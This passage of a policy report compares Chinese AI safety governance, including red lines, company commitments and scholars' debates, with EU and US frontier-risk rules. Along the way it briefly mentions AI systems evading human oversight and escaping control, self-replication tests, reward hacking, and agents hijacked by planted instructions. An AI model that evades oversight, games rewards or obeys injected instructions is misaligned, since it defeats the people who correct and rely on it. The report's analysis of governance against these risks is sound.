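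The framework also lets the threshold move with "societal resilience", a society's ability to absorb harm. Better screening of DNA orders or stronger computer defences could make a model acceptable that would have been too dangerous before. But open weights become available in every country at once, including poor countries where a hospital may run software that nobody has updated for years, and the framework has no rule for deciding whose resilience to measure. The farmland red line is cruder, but its figure is the same whoever applies it.

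Loss of control gets less attention. Tse and colleagues adopt version 2.0's red lines for it but leave it out of their analysis of open-weight risks, because they found no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. The evidence may well be thin, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open model that misbehaves, as a developer can with a closed model on its own servers.

### What companies have promised

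In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments. The government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) organised the effort through an industry alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support frontier safety research. They set no thresholds and did not say when they would hold a model back.

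A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these promises with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Seoul text is stricter on red lines. Its signatories agreed to define intolerable risks, publish how they would measure them, and stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and some other Chinese developers joined later.

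The Chinese companies renewed their own commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions founded that February. The network describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found the new text only slightly broader, with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known developer, did not take part.

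AI Frontiers also reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them from mainland China. The open-weight framework of November 2026, which Z.ai helped to write, partly fills this gap for the company. But it makes recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to stop at any particular result.

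### What companies have published

DeepSeek has published more about ordinary safety than about frontier risks. In a safety assessment included in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, published in September 2025, the company rated the model's own safety as moderate. It also acknowledged that better reasoning makes harmful answers more practical if a user gets past the safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. The same month, the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell what it tested or found.

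Z.ai has been more open than most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that it and xAI had begun to disclose more about how they assess risk. The reviewers still found the industry's tests narrow and weak, and its outside reviews far from independent.

Other developers have made changes without publishing a frontier-risk policy. ByteDance has reportedly created an AI data and safety department that ranks alongside its model-building team and its video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a team that supplies training data, and this still seems to be much of its work. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. It also described DeepSeek's efforts against "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task.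 These are practical safety measures, but outsiders can't tell from them at what point either company would stop.

CAICT could do the most to turn promises into comparable results. It works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, helps write national standards and already tests models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the second version of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, released in February 2026. The first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. The second adds "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. These additions go well beyond the compulsory content tests for public chatbots.

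The institute's published results have so far been strongest on code, where it assessed 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. It then invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. Registration is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model can stay away. CAICT also organised the commitments, so it is checking companies whose cooperation it needs, although its ties to the ministry may make those companies reluctant to refuse.

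Support for firm thresholds is growing among the people involved. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, recommends that where dangers are widespread and irreversible, developers test for them before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The listed members and contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. According to a note at the front, the conclusions do not represent the position of any individual or institution, so the report does not commit any of those companies to setting a threshold.

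## What do Chinese scholars argue about red lines and worst cases?

Chinese scholars have written more about why AI needs limits than about where to put them. Most scholars in this debate work in law, philosophy or international relations, and nearly all work for the state in some form, because China's leading universities and academies are public. They range from a doctoral student to the head of a military think tank, and their publications are not binding. They disagree about whether the worst case should guide policy and, if so, which one.

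### A Chernobyl for AI

Weng Chunlu (2025) makes the most literal attempt to apply bottom-line thinking to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (from two-stage control to four-stage avoidance). Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where Xi gave his 2019 speech on bottom-line thinking. A student's article does not give the School's position, but Weng uses the vocabulary that the School teaches to officials.

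Weng starts from the sociological idea that modernisation produces dangers that can halt it. He thinks AI could have an equivalent of nuclear power's Chernobyl. Like Xi, he divides dangers into black swans and gray rhinos. A black swan might be a medical AI that makes a fatal error nobody can trace. His gray rhinos include racial bias in face recognition, which people noticed early but tolerated, partly because the technology made money.

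He gives two reasons why AI is unusually dangerous. People and machines cannot follow each other's reasoning, so people waver between blind trust and suspicion. AI can also perceive something and act on it before anyone can step in. A self-driving car may spot a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so a sensor error directly changes how the car moves.

Weng describes ordinary risk control as having two stages. While a risk is developing, the authorities decide whether to act, and then they choose measures against the harm they expect. He thinks this neglects the source of the risk and what happens after the harm. He therefore sets out four stages: the source, the development of the risk, the harm, and the further trouble it sets off. One standard covers each step from one stage to the next.

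| Step | Standard | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| From source to development | Transparency | Independent audits of algorithms; AI that shows what it is about to do and why; records that trace data from collection to deletion |
| From development to harm | Prevention | Safety thresholds; plans for the worst case; several different kinds of backup |
| From harm to later effects | Interruption | Energy taxes on wasteful systems; payments to repair harm from older systems; minimum shares of human work |

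Weng uses Chernobyl as a symbol and says little about its causes, which would have supported his case for transparency. In 1986 the operators had disabled safety systems for a test, and the authorities had not told them about serious flaws in the reactor's design that independent audits might have exposed.

### Does the design produce a threshold?

Weng defines a safety threshold as the critical point in a system's development up to which people can still control its risks. The definition doesn't specify a capability to test for, so a regulator who applied it literally might find the threshold only by losing control.

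He gives no number because, he argues, a fixed threshold either holds the technology back or stops protecting people when conditions change. He wants a "breathing" (呼吸式) boundary that developers would keep adjusting based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past accidents. Developers would have to explain each change, show users the current safety level and compensate them if the service got worse.

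Yet Weng also describes the bottom line as uncrossable, which is hard to reconcile with letting developers move it to balance safety against efficiency. He could have avoided this problem by keeping the forbidden outcome fixed and letting developers move only the warning levels. Shanghai AI Laboratory does something similar by separating a red-line outcome from yellow-line scores.

He is firmer about the worst case, in which AI escapes human control, with values, science and social order collapsing together. He says designers should treat this as certain to happen rather than unlikely. He therefore wants a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker. He also wants developers to be liable for life, as officials are for farmland. If any region detected an extreme danger, the function involved would be frozen in similar systems worldwide until they passed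 a safety assessment. He does not say who could order foreign companies to do this.

Weng's list matching abilities to risks contains the only trigger that an official could apply immediately. Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and face a monthly "cognitive audit". But almost every leading chatbot can now write code, so the class would include both a chatbot that helps with homework and a model that can break into a power station. Robots that can act physically would need a deposit proportional to the most damage they could do, and someone would have to estimate that damage first.

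His most practical proposal, which doesn't require a threshold, is that a city that relies on AI should keep a simple offline system that can maintain the water and electricity supply. His least practical one, which he admits sounds like science fiction, is to create a profession of people who live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think. He takes the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels.

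### Acting without agreement

Liu Yidong (2024), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defends bottom-line thinking on different grounds in *底线思维与科技审度* (bottom-line thinking and the reconsideration of science and technology). He thinks the feeble response to the AI boom shows that humanity has entered a "high-risk society", and he partly blames a Western model of scientific development. People discuss the dangers but cannot agree, so they decide nothing. Liu argues that bottom-line thinking can break this deadlock.

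The logic is presumably that people can agree on what would be intolerable without agreeing on how likely it is. An expert who expects AI to escape control within five years and one who doubts it ever will can both support an emergency plan. This fits Xi's 2018 explanation, which ranked risks by the harm they could do. It also resembles maximin, the decision theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

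People also disagree about which outcome is worst, so bottom-line thinking can lead them to opposite policies. An official who most fears failing to develop, a concern raised in the 2025 white paper, will want to speed AI up, while one who most fears loss of control will want to slow it down.

Liu also draws on the philosopher Liu Dachun's "reconsideration of science and technology" (科技审度), which values balance, openness and decisions by consensus. This might help people choose between worst cases, but it again requires the agreement that bottom-line thinking was meant to make unnecessary. In the long run, Liu wants to change how science develops, which is a much larger project than regulating AI.

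Public agreement about AI risk may also be shallow. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), who writes for Tsinghua's security studies centre, recalls how scientists and policymakers in Shanghai "nodded gravely" when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. Dong thinks this apparent consensus hides a deep paradox.

### Red lines against extinction

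Zeng, Guan and colleagues begin *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* by choosing their worst case. They work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing. The lead author, Zeng Yi, sat on the national committee that issued the 2019 AI principles and later co-led the World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI. They discuss "redlines" and worst-case scenarios but don't mention bottom-line thinking or the holistic outlook, so any link to the Party's doctrine is an inference.

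They measure a disaster by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it hurts those people and how long recovery takes. An existential risk scores the maximum on all three. They consider only disasters that AI causes directly, which excludes a case where a worldwide halt to AI leads to stagnation and collapse. This keeps the analysis simple, but it does not address the government's worry about falling behind.

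Zeng and colleagues distinguish two attitudes to advanced AI. In constructive thinking, people start from trust and try to give AI human values so that humans and machines can live together. In preventive thinking, they start from distrust and set external limits that still hold if those values fail. Zeng and colleagues want both, and they class red lines as preventive. They point out that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics only describe how a robot behaves when it is working properly.

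In their model, a disaster has three phases. Something triggers a fault, the AI fails and starts to harm people, and the failure grows into a catastrophe. Society can remove likely triggers, react quickly to failures, or put obstacles between a failure and a catastrophe. They propose four red lines.

| AI must not… | How the line would help | What still needs defining |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass or mislead human oversight | Quick reaction to failures | Which decisions are "critical" |
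| Help anyone target the mass of people without consent | Fewer triggers | What counts as society's approval |
| Change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment without permission | Obstacles to escalation | Grey areas in any set of rules |
| Independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity | Slower spread of weapons and self-improving AI | Which technologies are beneficial |

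They contrast this with the five red lines in the March 2024 Beijing statement (replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception), which they find "somewhat ad hoc". The criticism is fair, but their own scheme is not fully systematic either, because they explain how the three-phase model leads to their own first three lines but not to the fourth. The Beijing lines have also been easier to test. Fudan researchers ran an experiment on the replication line within a year, but it is hard to imagine a test for whether a technology benefits humanity.

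The second red line, the boldest of the four, covers mass surveillance and the manipulation of information, with possible exceptions where people consent or democratic processes approve. Zeng and colleagues do not apply it to China. But in its 2017 plan, the State Council called for using AI to detect changes in the public's mood. A government that puts political security first would probably find this line the hardest to accept.

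### Turning AI into a security question

Other writers begin with national security and ask where AI fits. Li Yan (2024) works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. In *人工智能与国家安全* (AI and national security), Li distinguishes a "sense of security" (安全感), which means understanding why AI matters to national security and how AI affects it, from "securitisation" (安全化), which means working out how to protect national security in practice. Li gives more weight to securitisation, which leads to building up the state's capacity to act.

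Western scholars usually use "securitisation" differently, to mean that leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that people will accept measures they would otherwise resist. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University in Britain uses this sense to argue that Beijing is securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The two accounts are compatible, since one campaign can both build capacity and rally support, but Zeng examines securitisation as a political move, whereas Li treats it as a task for the state to do well.

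*人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* (2024), an article on systemic risk, applies the holistic outlook more directly. It argues that researchers sort AI risks into types but have no common way to compare them, or to handle public safety and national security together. It proposes treating each risk as a node in a network and studying the links between them, which turns Xi's 2016 warning about interlocking risks into a method. This method could help a regulator see how a flaw in one popular model might reach banks and hospitals at once, but it would not determine how much risk to accept at any node.

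In *Risk Response of Artificial Intelligence Production Mode*, Cai, Hu and Liu (2023) applied the holistic outlook to ChatGPT-style models within a year of ChatGPT's release. Two of the three were government researchers at the State Information Center.

### AI as a tool of state security

Scholars of political security often see the worst case as a public that loses faith in the political system. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, worry in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (how AI affects political security) that AI may distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken their identification with the political system. They want human gatekeepers to work alongside automated ones, but also want AI used to strengthen political security. Feng Shuai and Xue Shikun (2025), of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argue in *人工智能与政治安全形态演变* (AI and the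 changing form of political security) that AI is changing the security of power, institutions and values together.

Some scholars conclude that China has to lead in AI. Lan Zengni and Kang Sheng (2025) argue this in *人工智能诱发国家政治安全风险的运作机理、样态表征及规制路径* (how AI creates political security risks). They also call for Marxist principles and for using AI to manage political risk. In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University stress that leadership in AI brings power over standards, productivity and information.

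In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu Qichao makes the fullest case for AI as an instrument of the state. He heads a defence strategy think tank at the military's National University of Defense Technology. He cites the holistic outlook and criticises both those who see AI only as a tool and those who see it only as a threat, but most of his article is about what AI can do, such as combining intelligence, watching borders and advising commanders. Many of his examples are American. He reports, for instance, that AI systems in US military exercises cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to under a minute.

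Weng and Zhu disagree about this speed. Weng fears that fast automated decisions leave no time for a person to intervene. Zhu mostly sees speed as an advantage, though he keeps human supervision in his model of decision-making. He also warns that opaque systems can make it unclear who is accountable and can behave unpredictably when they interact.

Zhu wants supervision that varies with how people use AI, and a "negative list" for core areas of national security. Chinese officials already use negative lists to tell investors which industries are closed or restricted. Zhu doesn't suggest any entries for his list, so it could keep AI out of nuclear command or only keep foreign AI out of Chinese command systems.

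### The case against the nuclear comparison

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), both associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, want scholars to "de-securitise" AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy), they object to the habit of treating AI like nuclear weapons. As examples, they cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's proposals for AI arms control and the UN secretary-general's 2023 call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

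Their main objection is that regulators know less about the dangers of AI than about nuclear dangers. A nuclear regulator knows, for example, that enriched uranium is dangerous but may not know who has it. With AI, they see "common ignorance" (共同无知), in which no one, including regulators, can predict what the danger will be or where it will appear. Nuclear rivals also had clear limits, while AI rivals have not agreed on a "risk bottom line" (风险底线).

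Su and Jia add that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large plants, but AI spreads through open-source software and becomes valuable through wide use. They argue that strict controls would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries. Such controls could also start a race, because countries that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers might hurry to build AI before similar rules arrive. Su and Jia also reject the Cold War comparison because China and the United States depend on each other economically, and they accuse American hawks of using the comparison to win support for a tougher line on China. They suggest comparing AI with electricity, steam engines or food safety, or with aspartame and polyethylene, which go into many other products.

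The argument applies only partly to Weng, who compares AI with an accident at a power station and recommends audits and backups rather than a non-proliferation treaty. Common ignorance is a bigger problem for him, because people can't set a threshold for a danger they can't describe. But Su and Jia overstate this ignorance, since Chinese laboratories have already described some dangers, including self-replication and help with biological weapons, well enough to test for them, even if the tests are rough.

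Su and Jia also make AI look more like nuclear technology than they intend. They acknowledge that computing power became a bottleneck with large language models, and they advise governments to control the key components through which AI spreads rather than the finished product, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

### Sorting risks between countries

Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at Peking University, asks why rivals cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. His article *超越二元论* (beyond dualism), published in the same journal issue as Su and Jia's, argues that this depends on how much harm a risk could do and how easily people can recognise it, for instance through tests and audits. He does not treat ignorance as the general condition of AI.

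| | Easier to recognise | Harder to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | Joint control: AI in nuclear command | Rivalry: autonomous weapons, cyber operations |
| Lower risk | Shared development: smart factories, farming | Cautious separation: AI's energy use, creative industries |

Qi's strongest example is nuclear command. When Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they stressed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, even though their countries were competing hard over military AI. Each could see the danger without trusting the other. With autonomous weapons, each side finds it harder to judge what the other's systems will do, so it builds up its own weapons.

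Qi expects some hidden risks to change category as better technology and more data make them easier to recognise, turning rivalry into joint control. He does not give loss of control its own place in the scheme, but by his definitions it would probably count as high-risk and hard to recognise. States compete most in that category, even though a shared limit there would be especially valuable. Better tests for loss of control would therefore help diplomats as well as engineers.

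The scheme explains less than the table implies. Qi's civilian example of joint control is the data agreement between the European Union and Japan, but they already had friendly relations and might have cooperated anyway. He also considers recognisability more objective than the level of risk, which he admits depends partly on perception, but governments may disagree about whether a test has found anything.

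### Do officials use this work?

The authors' jobs show how close they are to government, but not whether anyone there listens to them.

| Author | Closeness to government | Words of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Weng | Student at the Party's school for officials | Bottom-line thinking |
| Liu Yidong | State academy | Bottom-line thinking |
| Zeng and colleagues | State academy; Zeng Yi on a national AI committee | Red lines, in the technical sense |
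| Li Yan | Think tank linked to the security ministry | National security |
| Zhu | Military university | Holistic outlook |
| Su and Jia | Public university | "Risk bottom line", as something rivals lack |
| Qi | Public university | None of the three main phrases |

Officials' influence on scholars is easier to trace than scholars' influence on officials. Zhu opens with the Third Plenum and the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI, and Qi draws on TC260's first framework to classify risks. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, organise *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (China's plan for global AI safety governance) around a diplomatic phrase about security that TC260 also used in that framework. Weng, Zhu, Qi, Su and Jia, and Zeng and colleagues do not report that any official has adopted their proposals.

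In June 2025, Weng proposed physical cut-offs and graded risks that look much like parts of the framework TC260 published that September. The resemblance does not show that Weng influenced the framework, because the committee had already suggested similar measures in 2024.

Scholars have ways to reach officials. Chen Kai and colleagues (2026) published *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* (AI for cybersecurity) in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, under the heading "National Think Tank in Science and Technology". *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on risk in an age of superintelligence, lists an adviser from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which houses TC260's secretariat. In Munich in February 2026, Tsinghua's security studies centre discussed AI misuse with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. It then published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*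 (2026), on misuse by terrorists and criminals, which includes a chapter by Qi.

Funding is a weaker guide to scholars' views, because the National Social Science Fund supported both Weng, who wants officials to plan for an AI Chernobyl, and Su and Jia, who want them to stop making nuclear comparisons. Li Yan, who works closer to the security services than most of these authors, wrote in 2024 that practical work on AI and national security had begun but that there were few frameworks to guide it.

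## How does the Chinese approach compare with Western frontier-risk frameworks?

Western governments and companies take varied approaches to frontier AI. The European Union (EU) requires developers to assess and limit the most serious risks of their largest models. California mostly requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York will soon do much the same. Several companies wrote such policies before any law required them. China's binding rules restrict what a public chatbot may say more tightly than these frameworks do, but they set no limit on a model's capabilities.

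### The Western rules

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI committed not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. At the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development. But OpenAI kept the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

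The EU's AI Act is binding. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion (10²⁵) calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more.

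The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, spells out how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. For each one, the developer defines levels of risk in advance and says which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

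California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a policy that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

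New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires faster incident reporting and creates a state office to oversee developers. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the nearest American equivalent to a red line set by government, but the governor negotiated its removal.

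### Side by side

| | EU | California and New York | China: binding rules | China: guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | CBRN, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Political content, discrimination, commercial and personal harms | Much the same as the EU, plus many ordinary harms |
| Who draws the line | Law sets the size of model; developer sets risk levels | Law sets the size; developer sets thresholds | The state | Expert bodies, often without figures |
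| What triggers it | 10²⁵ calculations, then the risk levels | 10²⁶ calculations; revenue for the heaviest duties | Opening a service to the public | Test scores, where they exist |
| What follows | Safeguards; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Whatever the developer's policy promises | No launch without filing | Safeguards or suspension, as advice |
| What is published | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | The policy, and a report on each new model | Names of filed services | Frameworks and some test results |
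| Who checks | The Commission; outside evaluators | State officials, without routine testing | CAC | Institutes, mostly on models they can get |
| Open weights | Full duties for systemic-risk models | No special rule | No special rule | Lower thresholds, staged release |

The EU also has red lines in the Chinese administrative sense, but they apply to uses of AI. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned, among other things, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. Violating these bans carries much larger fines than breaching the duties on frontier models. Officials in both the EU and China have set their firmest limits on conduct they can describe in a statute. They have left most limits on AI capabilities to developers and experts, though only the EU holds developers to the limits they set.

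The Western triggers rely on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities warrant it, but California would have to change its law to cover one. The Chinese trigger avoids this weakness, because a company that opens a chatbot to the public has to file however little computing power it used.

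China's trigger does not cover powerful models that a company keeps in-house. By contrast, California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU Code requires evaluations during development as well as before release.

Chinese and Western checks differ in scale as well as subject. Li Jiewei of the Zhejiang Daily reported that 1,112 generative AI services had completed China's filing process by the end of August 2026, and that another 731 applications or features had registered. Chinese authorities have also run campaigns against companies that skipped the process. Western regulators deal with far fewer developers but ask for more information about each model's dangerous abilities. Outsiders can learn the most about how a company judged such risks from California's published reports. The EU's full reports go to the Commission in confidence, and the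 public learns little more from a Chinese filing than that the service passed.

Chinese guidance on open weights is the most demanding in one respect, because Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to judge an open model by what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI had applied similar reasoning before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version stayed below the High level. But OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, while Chinese developers release many of theirs, so a rule about open weights would burden Chinese companies much more.

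### A model that learns to hack

Suppose a company in San Francisco and another in Beijing each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. In tests, both models break into a well-defended corporate network without help and find dozens of unknown flaws in widely used software. Both companies have revenue above 500 million dollars. The American company has signed the EU Code and plans to sell in Europe, while the Chinese company plans to launch only in China.

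| Moment | San Francisco | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the size limit | No comparable duty |
| Alarming test result | Apply the company's own policy; reassess the risk under the Code | No AI threshold; report flaws in its own products to the industry ministry within two days |
| Internal use | Send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | No comparable duty |
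| Launch | Publish a report in California; give the Commission a full one | File with the CAC after testing the 31 content risks |
| Attack on a power company | Report to the Commission within two days if it seriously disrupts the grid; California allows 15 days | Power company reports within an hour; developer acts against the user and reports |

The most useful Chinese duty at the testing stage comes from a 2021 regulation on software flaws, which does not mention AI. Companies that make network products must report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which passes the reports to a police-run centre and the national emergency response team. If the model finds a flaw in the Beijing company's own cloud software, the government learns of it within two days, but no one has to report that the company has a model that can find dozens of such flaws.

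Chinese officials know of the danger. TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 of its framework that AI has made cyberattacks far more automated and is reshaping the contest between attackers and defenders, and that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. But the framework is only guidance, and the Beijing model could pass the filing tests as easily as a much weaker one.

The American company faces a clearer decision before launch. If it has promised to hold back a model at this level until certain safeguards work, California can fine it for breaking the promise. But if its policy is vague, the state has little to enforce. The EU is stricter, because a signatory must justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the Commission can demand information, test the model itself and restrict it.

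After the attack, the Chinese reports would probably arrive first, but they would come from the victim and might not identify the AI the attackers used. The developer has to act only if it finds that a user is breaking the law through its service. It must then restrict or cut off the user, keep records and tell the authorities. It could not do this if the attackers had downloaded the weights and were running the model themselves.

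California's definition also has gaps. It covers cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover an attack in which a criminal steered the model at every step. It also might not cover a blackout that killed nobody and cost less than a billion dollars. The San Francisco company could therefore have to report an incident to the EU within two days but not have to report it to California.

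### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, co-led the November 2026 report of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. More than 50 experts had discussed the report's outline in March at a meeting that Zeng chaired (World Internet Conference, 2026). The two had also led the previous year's report (China Daily, 2025), in which they proposed a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risks, as Concordia AI noted.

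The new report covers five areas of risk and assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. It calls for capability thresholds to be set in advance, which goes beyond China's binding rules and is close to what signatories of the EU Code already commit to.

Comparing countries on common indicators is difficult when their rules have different aims. China and the EU both require an assessment before launch, so both would get credit in a simple count. But a model capable of hacking would be a serious concern in one assessment and barely show up in the other.

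The report's advice is also in tension with open source, the theme of the Wuzhen summit where it was released. It recommends that developers keep the means to shut down a dangerous system, which they give up when they release a model's weights. Tang (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*, a Xinhua dispatch on the closing day, reported that the organisers also issued an initiative with 18 proposals for open AI.

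Some of the speakers acknowledged the risks of open models. Zhao (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, quotes Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying that developers cannot recall an open model and that it lacks a closed model's outside filters. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, responded to worries about openness by saying that closed models carry risks too, but accepted that openness could increase them. Gao said colleagues were addressing this partly by limiting some abilities of the open models. Such limits are a real safeguard, and Gao's account goes further than most of DeepSeek's earlier statements, but Zhao does not report Gao saying which abilities DeepSeek limits or at what level.

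### The case for convergence

Chinese and Western lists of dangers have become very similar. The EU Code's four risks are almost the same as the four areas in which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI drew red lines, and California's law covers three of them. TC260 also lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the Western texts uses the Party's vocabulary, so any link to bottom-line thinking is an inference. But the EU Code calls for a safety margin to cover what developers' tests may have missed, which is a modest way of planning for the worse case.

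China and California have also both given AI incidents to officials who are used to dealing with rare disasters. China added AI to its national emergency plan, and California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, to receive reports of AI incidents.

Sam Daws, an adviser to an Oxford programme on AI governance, considers European, American and Chinese legislation highly similar on testing systems, deploying them safely and monitoring their performance (quoted in World Internet Conference, April 2026). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that countries usually begin with narrow, practical steps and build larger arrangements later, as they did with civil aviation and nuclear safety. One proposed step is to report serious AI incidents within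 about 72 hours, the limit New York has chosen.

The similarity is weaker evidence of agreement between governments than it first appears, because many of the same people work on both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led a report for a body based in Beijing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with a secretariat in Britain, lists among its contributors Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework. These exchanges are valuable and explain why the lists match so well, but they do not show that the CAC or the Politburo would stop a launch over anything on the lists.

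### The sceptical reading

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) argues that Chinese AI governance is a tool of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". In Remler's view, Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what it means at home. Remler writes that Western researchers who want to cooperate with China on shared risks are ignoring this.

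This is largely right about the binding content rules, but Remler's treatment of the guidance is selective. He gives "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" as examples of what version 2.0 of TC260's framework counts as safety risks. The framework also warns about CBRN weapons and AI that seizes power from people, which are safety concerns in any Western sense.

Remler's evidence about the models is more troubling for China's defenders. He reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CNAS takes the second figure from a US government evaluation of September 2025. The figure concerns hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that divert an agent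 from its user's task. It therefore measures how easily attackers can fool the agent, and provides little evidence about whether the model would help a criminal who asked.

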